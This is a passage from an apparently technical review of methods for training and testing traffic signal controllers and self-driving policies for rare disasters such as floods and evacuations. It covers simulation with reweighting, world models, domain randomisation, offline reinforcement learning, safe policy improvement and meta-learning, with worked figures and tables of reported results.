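Reweighting also can't account for the risk from an event that has zero probability in the simulator. In O'Kelly and colleagues' tests, every car started at between 10 and 20 metres per second. The search could change how often each speed in that range occurred but not the range itself, so it could never start a run with a stationary car on the motorway. If a programmer added one by hand, p(x) would still be zero in the original simulator, so its weight L(x) would be zero and the estimated risk would not change.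 Someone would first have to estimate a realistic probability from outside data, such as breakdown records for stationary cars or flood records for water on a road.

### Dense reinforcement learning and newer test generators

In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the idea of training only on critical moments in a method called dense reinforcement learning. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for automated vehicles, the researchers removed the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. Mcity claims that this cuts the cost of testing by a factor of a thousand.

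The surrounding cars learned from this condensed data when to endanger the car under test. The method therefore finds a car's failures a thousand times faster, but this does not mean that a car learns to handle rare events that much faster.

Designers of such tests usually work with a stand-in for the tested car, since they can't run the actual one millions of times while building the test. To deal with the errors this causes, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to find the situations in which the real car and its stand-in differ most in safety, and adjusts the test to them.

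Newer methods generate whole traffic scenes. *RiskFlow* (2026) notes that earlier importance sampling generally relied on scenario settings that engineers had defined, and that diffusion models can produce more varied traffic. These models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, are slow because they build each scene in many steps and repeat the process as the simulated car moves.

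*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) transfers patterns from real crash records, which are scarce and uneven, into recordings of ordinary traffic to generate more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. Five driving planners that looked similar on ordinary scenes differed more clearly on this set. The set is useful for testing how cars handle other drivers' mistakes, but it doesn't cover events such as floods or blackouts, which change driving conditions for everyone at once.

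For training, a developer can leave out the weights and simulate a flood in half of the episodes, but the policy then learns to do well where floods happen half the time. As with the concert crowd, it will learn a compromise between flooded and ordinary days unless its inputs show when there is a flood. Some of the policies trained on incidents in T-REX were worse on ordinary days.

### Whether a simulated flood behaves like a real one

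Simulators handle some physical effects of bad weather reasonably well. Al Rafi and colleagues represent snow by cutting acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared and normal braking from 4.5 to 1.5. A car travelling at about 48 km/h then needs 60 metres to stop instead of 20. But as many simulated drivers set out as on a dry day, and none of them abandons a car on a hill.

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict how scenes change over time. It generates what a car's sensors would detect next after each action the car takes. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce data for lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, as well as camera images.

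According to Waymo, this lets it simulate situations that its cars have never recorded. Engineers can change the weather or add an object by typing a request. They can also move other road users or send the simulated car on a different route from the recorded one. The examples include a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, an encounter with an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its cars for "some of the most rare and complex scenarios".

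Two months later, in April, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the company recalled its fleet. Being able to generate flood scenes in February was therefore not enough by itself to keep Waymo's cars out of floods. But the incident does not show that training on simulated floods failed, because Waymo's announcement does not say that the driving policy trained on these scenes. Waymo may have used them only for testing, or may not yet have used them at all when the car drove into the water.

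The announcement also gives no measure of how accurate the flood scenes are. A video model can learn what floodwater looks like from ordinary footage, but a driving policy must account for how deep the water is and whether it can move the car. The water in Waymo's example is stagnant, while the water in San Antonio carried the car into a creek. Engineers could check the simulation by filming real floods of known depth and speed and comparing the simulated car's movement with that of a real one. Waymo can convert dashcam videos into simulations and says this gives the most realistic results, so a collection of flood videos might be a good starting point.

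### What is known about drivers in an evacuation

Human behaviour is harder to simulate than water. To train signals for an evacuation, a developer has to specify when people leave, which roads they choose, whether they follow diversions and how many ignore red lights. Liu and Feng point out that a policy becomes too cautious if the simulator exaggerates other road users' dangerous behaviour, and fails unexpectedly if the simulator understates it.

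Feng and Lin (2021) reconstructed the traffic flow during the evacuation of Florida before Hurricane Irma in 2017. A developer can use this kind of reconstruction to set the demand in a simulator, because it shows how many cars used a road and when. But traffic counts don't show why drivers chose a road, or what they would have done if the signals had been different. These counts also cover only a hurricane evacuation, for which people usually have days to prepare, whereas they may have minutes to escape a wildfire.

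The missing details can determine whether a signal plan is safe. Suppose a junction has four lanes waiting at red in each cycle and 40 cycles an hour, so 160 drivers an hour are first in line at a red light. The simulator works equally smoothly whether 0.1% or 2% of them are set to drive through it. At 0.1%, this happens about once every six hours. At 2%, it happens about three times an hour, and a signal plan that depends on drivers stopping is no longer safe.

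O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when the model of normal traffic is accurate, although it can still find dangerous situations when the model is wrong. They built their model of human drivers from recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. A developer could use the same method to discover that a policy fails when many drivers ignore signals, but would not know how likely that behaviour is in an evacuation.

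### A signal controller trained for disruption

Most signal controllers learn to reduce delay on normal days. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, trained one to help a road network recover from a disruption. The controller's reward includes the relative area index, which adds up over time the gap between the network's normal and disrupted performance. A low index means the disruption was mild, short, or both.

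HEP Journals' press release *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026) describes a controller that observes the flow and capacity of each road and adjusts how the signals divide their green time. Xiang and colleagues simulated disruptions by cutting the capacity of selected roads by 25%, 50% or 75% in two standard test networks, based on Sioux Falls and Anaheim. They compared the controller with fixed timing and two other conventional methods, one of which, equi-saturation control, balances the load on the approaches to a junction.

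The table shows how much lower the index was with the learned controller than with each alternative.

| Network and junctions | Capacity cut | Against equi-saturation | Against capacity-based | Against fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, three roads meeting | 75% | 49.6% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Sioux Falls, five roads meeting | 50% | 23.1% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| Sioux Falls, five roads meeting | 75% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 67.0% |
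| Anaheim, six roads meeting | Severe | 44.6% | 59.4% | 51.7% |

With five roads meeting and a 75% cut, the index was 4.71 under the resilience reward and 5.55 under a reward that counted only total travel cost. More than half of the advantage over equi-saturation control came from using the resilience reward.

These results are encouraging for a long closure, such as a damaged bridge, but they fit a sudden disaster less well. The simulated travellers adjust their routes and departure times after each trip, and in the reported cases the network takes 28 to 51 rounds of these adjustments to settle. According to HEP Journals, a round is not a calendar day. However long a round lasts, people evacuating normally make the journey once, so they have no previous attempt to learn from.

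The controller also receives each road's reduced capacity as an input. This is the kind of explicit information that Nguyen and colleagues thought their controllers lacked, and it may be one reason for the good results. In a real flood, someone would have to quickly measure or estimate how much traffic each road could still carry.

As in T-REX, a flood in this model only delays cars, so the controller is not trained to keep them out of the water. A developer could add a penalty for sending cars that way, but penalties can be badly designed too. Al Rafi and colleagues at first scored fairness by comparing how many cars each approach had released. A gridlocked junction scored very well under this rule because it released almost no cars from any approach, so they had to add a penalty for waiting. A policy trained on a perfectly realistic disaster can still learn a bad response if the reward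 has a flaw like this.

### From the simulator to the road

Domain randomisation is meant to prepare a policy for real conditions that the simulator doesn't match. The training program changes the simulator's settings at random in every episode. Al Rafi and colleagues, for example, vary drivers' following times between 0.5 and 5 seconds and their maximum acceleration between 0.1 and 7 metres per second squared. The policy learns to do well on average across all the variations, and researchers hope the real world will resemble another one.

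Sim2Signal is the broadest test so far of whether such methods work for traffic signals, covering 18 methods, ten road networks and 33 differences between training and use. It trains policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and then runs them in another, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. The two simulators agree closely until the researchers introduce a difference, such as faulty detectors, delayed signals, slower driving or a new objective.

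Performance dropped with every type of difference. It dropped most when a requested green took 20 to 60 seconds to appear, but methods that predicted the traffic at the end of this delay recovered most of the loss. Results for faulty detectors and changed driving were much less consistent. The next table shows average travel times in seconds when detector readings contained random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The randomised policies had trained with errors of 1.5 to 5.

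| Network | Junctions | Learned, no errors | Learned, with errors | Randomised, with errors | Max-pressure, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City | 1 | 127 | 1,285 | 133 | 134 |
| Cologne | 1 | 55 | 63 | 61 | 117 |
| Ingolstadt | 1 | 36 | 42 | 77 | 50 |
| Ingolstadt | 7 | 83 | 497 | 138 | 109 |
| Tempe | 16 | 82 | 283 | 170 | 98 |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 359 | 672 | 650 | 421 |

At the Bullhead City junction, randomisation turned a complete breakdown into nearly normal traffic, even though the errors were four times larger than any in training. At the single Ingolstadt junction, randomisation made traffic worse, even with errors well inside the training range. When the errors had a standard deviation of 3, travel time was 40 seconds without randomisation and 108 seconds with it, so covering a condition in training does not guarantee a good response to it.

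Max-pressure control, which needs no training, had shorter travel times than the randomised policy in eight of the ten networks at this level of error. Some of the other learned methods also did better than the randomised policy, particularly one that estimated the true values behind faulty readings. Each learned method was trained only once, so a repeat might change some of the closer results.

The learned policies also performed badly under ordinary conditions. When detectors at the Bullhead City junction covered only the last 100 metres of each lane, travel time under the untreated policy rose to 2,333 seconds. Few real detectors reach that far, since video systems cover about 60 metres and wire loops in the road cover up to about 35.

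Sim2Signal probably overstates how well the learned methods perform. For each of these tests, Al Rafi and colleagues evaluated up to 100 versions of a policy in the stand-in for reality and reported the best five. A city can't test that many versions during a flood to find the best ones. Some methods also use 100 episodes from the stand-in to learn how it differs from the simulator, and no city has a hundred hours of recorded flood traffic at each junction.

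Domain randomisation needs no data from the new event, so it is one of the few methods in the benchmark that a developer could use for an event that hasn't happened yet. When driving conditions changed, as in rain or snow, it recovered about as much as most of the methods that had 100 episodes to learn from. This is a good result for simulation, but the benchmark introduces each kind of change separately, whereas a flood would slow traffic, damage detectors and change the city's priorities at the same time.

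### Learning general skills instead of particular disasters

The best argument for simulated training is that a policy may not need to train on the exact disaster it later faces. If its training is varied enough, it may learn general skills, such as keeping a safe distance or holding back traffic when the next road is full. A flood causes longer queues, weaker braking and broken detectors, and a policy that has learned to handle each of these separately may cope when they occur together.

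Several results support the idea that general skills learned in training can transfer to unfamiliar conditions. The randomised policy in Bullhead City coped with errors far outside its training, and the speed-limit controllers on the I-24 motorway handled unscheduled congestion after training in a simulator. Gigaflow's policy also did well on benchmarks that other groups had designed. If general skills transfer this well, it matters less how rarely disasters appear in training, because the policy can be ready for a one-in-10,000 flood without having trained on one.

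Most people who come to a flooded road have never practised on one, but many turn round because they know from outside driving that moving water is strong. A policy trained only on traffic has had no chance to learn this. A world model trained on general video might supply some of that knowledge to the simulator, and the policy could then learn it through training, provided the simulated water carries cars away.

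General skills are most likely to help when a disaster makes a familiar problem worse, as the concert crowd mostly does. They are less reliable when the disaster changes which action is right, as it did for the Waymo car that slowed down before entering the water in San Antonio. In an evacuation with reversed lanes, a car may do worse the better it has learned to obey the arrows on the road.

Developers can test for general skills by leaving whole kinds of event out of training and seeing how the policy handles them. The sample size is then the number of kinds of event, however many times the developer runs each one. If a policy passes on all of ten kinds that it never trained on, and those ten were a random sample of possible disasters, it could still fail on up to 26% of the rest, by the same calculation that leads to the rule of three. In practice the ten would not be a random sample,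 because developers can only choose from the disasters they can simulate.

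## Learning from recorded data instead of live trials

One advantage of recorded traffic over simulated traffic is that the drivers were real. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes about 3.15 million decisions a year, six times as many as Alsaqabi used for training. If a city has logged those decisions and what followed them, a policy could learn from the log without experiments on the road.

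Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the method as training a policy on a fixed dataset, collected once, and running the policy only after training has finished. Alsaqabi also uses "offline" for training in a simulator. This can mislead readers, because a controller can try any action and see the result in a simulator, but not with a fixed log.

### How an untried green phase wins

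Each entry in the log has four parts: the state s, the action a that the old controller took, the reward r, and the next state s′. The training program draws entries at random and moves Q(s, a) towards the same target as a live learner would use:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the maximum covers every possible next action, including those the old controller never took in that state. A neural network estimates the values of these actions by extrapolating from other states and actions, and nothing in the log can correct those estimates.

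The invented figures below describe one state at a junction with four phases.

| Green phase | Times in log | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south, straight ahead | 600 | −30 | −30 |
| East–west, straight ahead | 350 | −34 | −34 |
| North–south, left turns | 50 | −38 | −37 |
| East–west, left turns | 0 | −45 | −25 |

The left turns from east and west are the worst choice, but the new policy picks them because they have the highest estimate. The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ at 0.9, an action that earned a reward of −15 and led to this state has a target of −15 − 22.5 = −37.5 instead of the correct −15 − 27 = −42.

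Picking the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose four signal phases are missing from the log, each has a true value of −45, and the network's estimates average −45 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the four estimates will average about −35. The policy follows that highest estimate, so estimates that are too low do not offset those that are too high.

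A live learner would eventually try the phase, see the queues grow and lower its estimate. A learner limited to recorded data cannot correct itself this way, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) identify as the central difficulty of offline learning in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their comparisons, the log came from an expert policy controlling a simulated one-legged robot. A standard method designed for live learning scored 0.7 on that log, whereas copying the recorded actions scored 109.

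### Conservative Q-learning and the price of pessimism

The usual remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic about actions that the log doesn't support. Conservative Q-learning does this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Averaged over the states in the log, and in slightly simplified notation, that quantity is

α [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions] + ½ (Q(s, a) − target)²

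The sum runs over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term ln Σ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers whichever estimates are highest. Subtracting the average raises the estimates of logged actions in proportion to how often they appear. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning error, computed only for logged actions.

In the table's example, over 99% of the initial downward push falls on the unrecorded left turns. No log entry raises their value, so it keeps falling. The other three phases have targets, so with α at 1 their values settle at about −30.5, −33.2 and −36.1. The policy then chooses north–south traffic going straight ahead, which is the best option. Kumar and colleagues' method scored 109.9 on the expert robot log, level with copying, and did far better than copying on logs that mixed expert and random behaviour.

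Pessimism also suppresses good actions that the old controller rarely took. For example, in a state with two phases, the usual phase might have 98% of the records and a value of −30, while the rare one has 2% and a value of −28, with enough examples in the log to establish that the rare phase is better. With α at 1, the estimates settle at −29.9 for the usual phase and −32.1 for the rare one, so the policy keeps choosing the usual phase. It chooses the rare phase only if α is below about 0.08, and a penalty that weak gives less protection against phases with no records.

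Kumar and colleagues show that a larger log needs a smaller α, but designers still have to choose its value. Their results on Atari video games fit the idea that pessimism helps most when data are scarce. With 1% of the available records, their method beat two less cautious ones in all five games, and with 10% it came first in three. Scarcity matters in a flood because the right action, such as a very long red on a busy approach, may rarely appear in an ordinary log.

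Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to make value estimates less excessively pessimistic by learning from sequences of recorded steps rather than single steps. This keeps the estimates closer to what the policy that produced the data actually achieved. They report consistent gains over single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks and propose using the result as a starting point for further training with live interaction.

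Neither method is designed for unfamiliar states. Kumar and colleagues point out that training evaluates the Q-function only in states from the log, so the penalty deals with unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Once in use, the policy may still reach states that are not in the log. A flood produces such states and also changes what happens after familiar ones.

### Judging a new policy from old records

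Before a city switches to a new policy, it needs an estimate of how well that policy would do. Importance weighting can provide one from the old log, using the same kind of correction as the simulated floods with altered probabilities. Each record is a sequence of decisions, and its weight is

weight = product over all steps of [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The estimated return of the new policy is the average, over all records, of weight times recorded return. If the old controller gave the side road a green 20% of the time in some state and the new one would do so 60% of the time, a record with that one decision counts three times.

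Over long sequences the method runs out of usable records. Suppose the new policy always makes one definite choice and the old controller made the same choice 90% of the time. A single disagreement gives a record a weight of zero, and the share of 50-step records without any disagreement is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

About five of 1,000 such records count, each with a weight of 194. The 50 decisions in each record, made at ten-second intervals, cover only eight minutes and 20 seconds. For a three-hour evacuation with 1,080 decisions, about 4 in 10⁵⁰ records would match, so no real log could be long enough.

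Kumar and colleagues mention methods that make better use of the data by estimating how often each policy visits each state, which reduces random error but introduces bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that operators need a lower bound on a policy's value at a stated level of confidence, not just a high predicted value. It obtains approximate bounds by learning a model of the environment from the log and repeating the calculation on resampled data. This takes far less data than importance weighting, but the bound depends on the model, and a model learned only from dry days doesn't capture how traffic behaves on wet roads.

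The formula requires the old controller to have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Actuated traffic signals follow fixed rules, so if the controller's full state is known, every action but one has zero probability. A city could add random choices to its current controller to get a more useful log, but that would be live exploration.

### A guarantee of not doing much worse

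Some methods avoid evaluating a completely different policy and make only the changes that the log can support. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, aim for a guarantee of the form

P[return of new policy ≥ return of old policy − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 0.05 and ζ is 2, "safe" means only that there is at least a 95% chance that the new policy's expected return is no more than 2 below the old one's.

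Their method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the old one did. It optimises freely among the remaining actions. In the table's example, with a threshold of 100, only the two straight-ahead phases have enough records. The north–south left turns keep their old share of 5% and the east–west left turns keep their share of zero, so the overestimate of −25 has no effect. The other 95% goes to the better straight-ahead phase.

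The formal guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. Laroche and colleagues start from a known result in which every action in every state needs at least

N = 8 V² / [ζ² (1 − γ)²] × ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ)

records, where V is the largest possible return, |X| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A very coarse description of a junction might have 100 states and eight phases. With γ at 0.9, δ at 0.05 and ζ at a tenth of V, N is about 6.4 million. For all 800 combinations of state and phase, that comes to roughly 1,600 years of decisions at ten-second intervals, even if the old controller tried all of them equally often.

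When the new policy copies the old one wherever records are scarce, the dataset no longer needs enough records for all 800 combinations. But a useful formal bound still requires a high threshold for any part of the policy that changes, so Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as an adjustable setting and support their method with experiments. They generated 100,000 datasets for each test and examined the average result both overall and in the worst 1% of cases.

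Two follow-up papers relax the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty rises. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers the case where the old policy is unknown and the program must estimate it from the log. This could apply to a junction that a police officer was directing by hand.

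In all these results, both returns are for the environment that produced the log. Suppose the log comes from ordinary days, when the old policy has a return of −30 and the new one, which gives the main road longer greens, has −28. In a flood, the main road leads into water and the returns are −45 and −60. The guarantee is correct for ordinary days, but it does not cover the flood, where the new policy is much worse.

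From the log, the method estimates the probability of each next state and the average reward, with a margin of error around each. The proof's guarantee covers every environment within those margins. A larger log of ordinary traffic makes the margins smaller, so the guarantee covers fewer environments, all closer to an ordinary day. Ten more years of dry-weather data, for example, would make the guarantee less likely to cover a flood.

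In an unfamiliar event such as a flood, the method can usefully fall back on the old policy. It does so if the flood produces observations that are rare in the log, because their counts are low. But if the detectors report ten waiting cars, as on any other day, the counts are high and the new policy applies what it learned on dry roads. The old policy may also have been poor in floods, so falling back on it may not help.

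### The Alaska project and other work on signals

TRB's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Intersection Management in RITI Communities* proposed training traffic signals for rare disasters by making extreme events more common in the SUMO traffic simulator and correcting for this with importance sampling. The Center for Safety Equity in Transportation, based at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, supports research for rural, isolated, tribal and indigenous (RITI) communities, where extreme weather can do disproportionate damage to the transport system. According to the center, the project began in August 2020 and had a budget of $60,265.

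The final report under the same title, by Xiao (2024) of the University of Hawaii, describes that idea, but its main experiments compare offline methods on ordinary simulated traffic. Xiao used three road layouts from Cologne and three from Ingolstadt, and generated five logs for each layout by running five controllers. Two were "expert" controllers that had already learned by trial and error in simulation, one with a deep Q-network (DQN) and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the controller's policy directly.

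Xiao then trained policies with two methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, and MARWIL also copies them but gives more weight to actions that led to higher rewards. The table shows the average delay in seconds for MARWIL.

| Scenario | Fixed-time log | Max-pressure log | Greedy log | DQN log | PPO log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one junction | 67.3 | 49.2 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 67.4 |
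| Cologne, corridor | 60.1 | 102.5 | 177.2 | 30.1 | 31.7 |
| Cologne, region | 79.1 | 40.5 | 62.9 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 55.3 | 47.3 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 125.8 | 99.6 | 69.3 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 180.1 | 177.6 | 98.3 | 79.8 | 84.3 |

The controller that produced the log mattered far more than the learning method. In the Cologne region, delay was 79.1 seconds with the fixed-time log and about 30 seconds with either expert log. MARWIL had less delay than behaviour cloning in 24 of the 30 comparisons, but usually by only a second or two, which Xiao considers inconclusive with ten trials each. Expert logs were not always better. At the single Cologne junction, the PPO log gave worse results than the max-pressure log.

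These results are less encouraging for a real city because the best logs came from policies that had already explored in a simulator, whereas a city's own records would come from fixed-time, actuated or conventional adaptive control. Both methods also imitate the log, so they have limited room to improve on it. Xiao recommends testing methods designed to outperform the old controller, which include conservative Q-learning.

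The report suggests that offline learning is suitable for rare disasters because it mimics a situation in which the training data lack some events. Its experiments don't test this, because Xiao trained and tested each policy on the same road layout and traffic scenario, and none of the published results involves extreme weather.

Other studies use more realistic logs. Real detectors don't record every driver's delay, so *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (2023) infers the rewards from historical data at a real junction, then uses them to learn a policy. It reports better results than conventional control and other offline methods, but the tests ran in a simulator built to match the same historical data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) claim that *DataLight* outperforms both online and offline methods by adding vehicle speeds and positions to the controller's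 input.

Two papers apply offline learning to narrower tasks. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) gives approaching emergency vehicles a green light using a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences which action tends to precede a desired return. Recorded data suits this task because ambulances pass through a city's junctions every day, so the records can contain thousands of examples. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) deals with traffic that mixes human-driven and automated vehicles. It builds physical knowledge into the model it learns, which may help the model extrapolate.

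### Driving from recorded trips

For driving, the evidence that offline reinforcement learning improves on imitation is stronger. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained one policy to copy human drivers and another with conservative Q-learning, using the same type of neural network and the same data, about 200,000 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. In 1,000 simulated scenes not used in training, the Q-learning policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best imitator and had 7.4 times fewer collisions.

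An imitator's small steering errors gradually take the car into positions that no human driver in the data was in, and the imitator has not learned how to get back. Conservative Q-learning also learns which situations lead to good results, so it can prefer actions that return the car to a familiar path. Guillen-Perez rewarded progress along the route and penalised harsh movements and getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The imitator had no reward, so the large gain came from the combination of this reward and the learning method.

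The 1,000 test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes, so they are new examples of familiar driving. The policy also receives ten points along the human driver's intended path. If that driver steered round an obstacle, the points may already lead round it. In a flood, the car would have to find its own detour. The policy's inputs describe the 15 nearest road users, lane lines, crossings and traffic rules, but not the road surface, so two scenes that differ only in the depth of water would give it identical inputs.

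*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues that training should sample a log's unusual scenes more often than its ordinary ones, even when the log is a high-quality collection of human driving. This addresses the curse of rarity for near misses and difficult merges but, as with simulators, it doesn't help with events that are missing altogether.

### Logs from past disasters

Offline learning avoids live exploration, but the recorded data may not cover an unfamiliar event. Records from disasters could help, but few exist. *Beacon* (2024) describes itself as the first public dataset of natural driving at junctions during blackouts. It can help developers simulate how drivers negotiate priority. But a signal without power takes no actions, so the data can't show a signal controller which phase would have worked best after power returned.

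A log from a flood would usually contain signal actions, but a different policy from the one being trained chose them. If the old controller kept giving the flooded approach ten-second greens for three hours, the log would show cars driving into the water but no long red that would have kept them out. Plain Q-learning might greatly overestimate or underestimate the value of that red. Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimated value because it is missing from the log, and Laroche and colleagues' method copies the old greens. Both methods avoid untested actions, so in this case they would keep giving greens to the flooded approach.

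A log of an officer who closed the approach would be much more useful because it would contain the right action. Simão and colleagues' method could estimate the officer's policy from the log without anyone writing the policy down. But one officer at one junction provides few examples of anything else, and the controller could copy the decision reliably only if its inputs showed the water the officer saw.

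In a review of the mathematical results, Xiao notes that learning the best policy from a fixed log can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. One of the strongest results avoids this growth, but only if the policy that produced the log visited every possible state and took the best action in each at least some of the time. A city whose old controller had done that in a flood would already have records of a good response, and would mainly need to distinguish it from the bad ones.

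## Retraining and fine-tuning from an existing policy

A city with no useful log of a flood may still have a policy that runs its junctions well on dry days. Much of what that policy has learned, such as serving the longest queue, should remain useful during a flood. Fine-tuning continues training this policy on data from the new conditions, while retraining starts from scratch.

Retraining and fine-tuning both need data about the new conditions, which can come from three sources. A simulator can generate the data if it already represents the event. Detectors and cameras can record the data passively once the event has begun. Or the controller can change its actions on the road and learn from the results, which is live exploration even if the prior policy was good. Papers on adaptation often use the phrase "interaction with the target environment", which can refer to either a simulator or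 a real street. In every signal study below, the target was another simulation, so we need to ask what would replace it in a real event for each method.

### What fine-tuning changes

A neural network stores its policy in a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Each training update measures the network's error, or loss L, on a batch of data D and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

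new θ = θ − α ∇L(θ; D)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives that direction, and α is the learning rate. Fine-tuning uses the same rule as the original training but starts from different weights and uses different data.

For a controller based on Q-values, the loss is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target. Because the target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, a bad outcome affects the estimates for earlier decisions one step at a time. Suppose a series of green lights into a flooded road blocks the junction behind it four decisions later. If each update covers the whole sequence once, the first update lowers only the value of the last decision before the blockage, and the value of the first decision doesn't fall until the fourth update. Taschin and colleagues suggest this delay as a reason why very brief adaptation fails when the new traffic differs greatly from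 the old.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a few updates will be enough. MetaLight, the controller whose performance Taschin and colleagues plotted against their measure of shift, works this way. Its training covers many traffic scenarios and has two loops. In the inner loop, the program copies the starting weights and updates the copy on data from one scenario, i:

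θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Dᵢ)

In the outer loop, it tests the adapted copies on fresh data D′ᵢ and moves the starting weights so as to reduce the errors that remain after adaptation:

new θ = θ − β ∇ Σ L(θᵢ; D′ᵢ)

The sum runs over the scenarios, and β is a second learning rate.

A hypothetical policy with a single weight w shows the effect. Its loss is ½w² on ordinary days, which is lowest at w = 0, and 4.5(w − 10)² in a surge, which is lowest at w = 10. An error of the same size adds nine times as much loss in a surge. Standard training on both settles at w = 9. With a step size α of 0.1, one update on surge data covers 90% of the distance to 10, but one update on ordinary data covers only 10% of the distance to 0. Meta-learning therefore gives a starting point of w = 1, close to the value that takes longer to reach. After one update for each kind of day, made separately from that starting point,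 the two losses add up to about 4, compared with 33 when starting from w = 9.

Before that update, though, the meta-learned policy has a loss of 364.5 in a surge, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary policy. A meta-learned policy can therefore be much worse than an ordinary one until it adapts. If the first surge data come from running it at the junction, drivers are subjected to that worse performance while the data are collected.

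### How well MetaLight adapted

All four researchers on the MetaLight evaluation were affiliated with the company Virtual Traffic Lights LLC, and two also held university posts. They may therefore have a commercial interest in how such methods perform.

MetaLight trained on 25 variations of five synthetic traffic patterns at one junction, then adapted to five test scenarios. In the first three, each movement's share of the traffic varied more than in training. In the last two, the shares stayed closer to those in training, but the total volume rose by 30%. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The last column is for a policy that received no training on the test traffic, with an exception explained below.

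| Test scenario | MetaLight, adapted | Policy trained for that traffic | Unadapted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, changed shares | 97 | 79 | 85 |
| 2, changed shares | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| 3, changed shares | 101 | 96 | 106 |
| 4, higher volume | 116 | 110 | 124 |
| 5, higher volume | 153 | 147 | 245 |

Adapting MetaLight took about 2 minutes of computing, while training a new policy took about 2 hours. These times give a 60-fold speedup, not the 120-fold speedup stated in the paper. However, travel times were longer with the adapted policy, by 22% in the first scenario, 12% in the second and 4% or 5% in three others. Results stayed stable up to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.12 from the training traffic and then worsened. The worst case had a divergence of 0.209.

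The unadapted policy beat MetaLight in the first two scenarios. The first result means little because, according to the text, this policy had been trained on scenario 1. In the second scenario, it was also two seconds better than the policy trained for that traffic. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Scenario 5 is the best evidence for adaptation. Extra volume made the unadapted policy 66% slower than a policy trained for that traffic, and two minutes of adaptation removed nearly all of that loss. Adaptation helped most in this scenario, but an operator relying on the divergence would have had little reason to adapt, because the divergence ignores volume.

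The evaluation also used the Orem traffic counts. Taschin and colleagues write that the unadapted policy did better than MetaLight and ordinary retraining for the evening peak in both of their experiments, but only one of the two tables supports this.

| Original training | MetaLight, evening | Policy trained for the evening | Unadapted policy, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning peak | 96 | 87 | 102 |
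| Midday peak | 90 | 89 | 85 |

The unadapted policy was the slowest of the three after training on the morning but the fastest after training on midday, possibly because midday's counts are closer to the evening's. The divergence from morning to evening is about 0.21, as calculated earlier, and the same formula gives about 0.08 from midday to evening. A policy trained on a similar period may need no adaptation, in which case MetaLight gains nothing by changing it. The tables are consistent with this explanation, but two cases with single figures can't establish it.

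The researchers trained versions of MetaLight that adapted using between one and ten updates. Travel time fell slightly with up to three updates, then rose because further updates damaged the policy. The researchers propose making the updates smaller or limiting how much the policy can change.

All of this adaptation used data from CityFlow, a simulator that already contained the new traffic. At a real junction, engineers could set up such a simulation from passive vehicle counts, because only demand had changed. Counts alone would not be enough for a flood, because the simulator would also need a model of how cars behave in water.

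### Reusing the most similar policy

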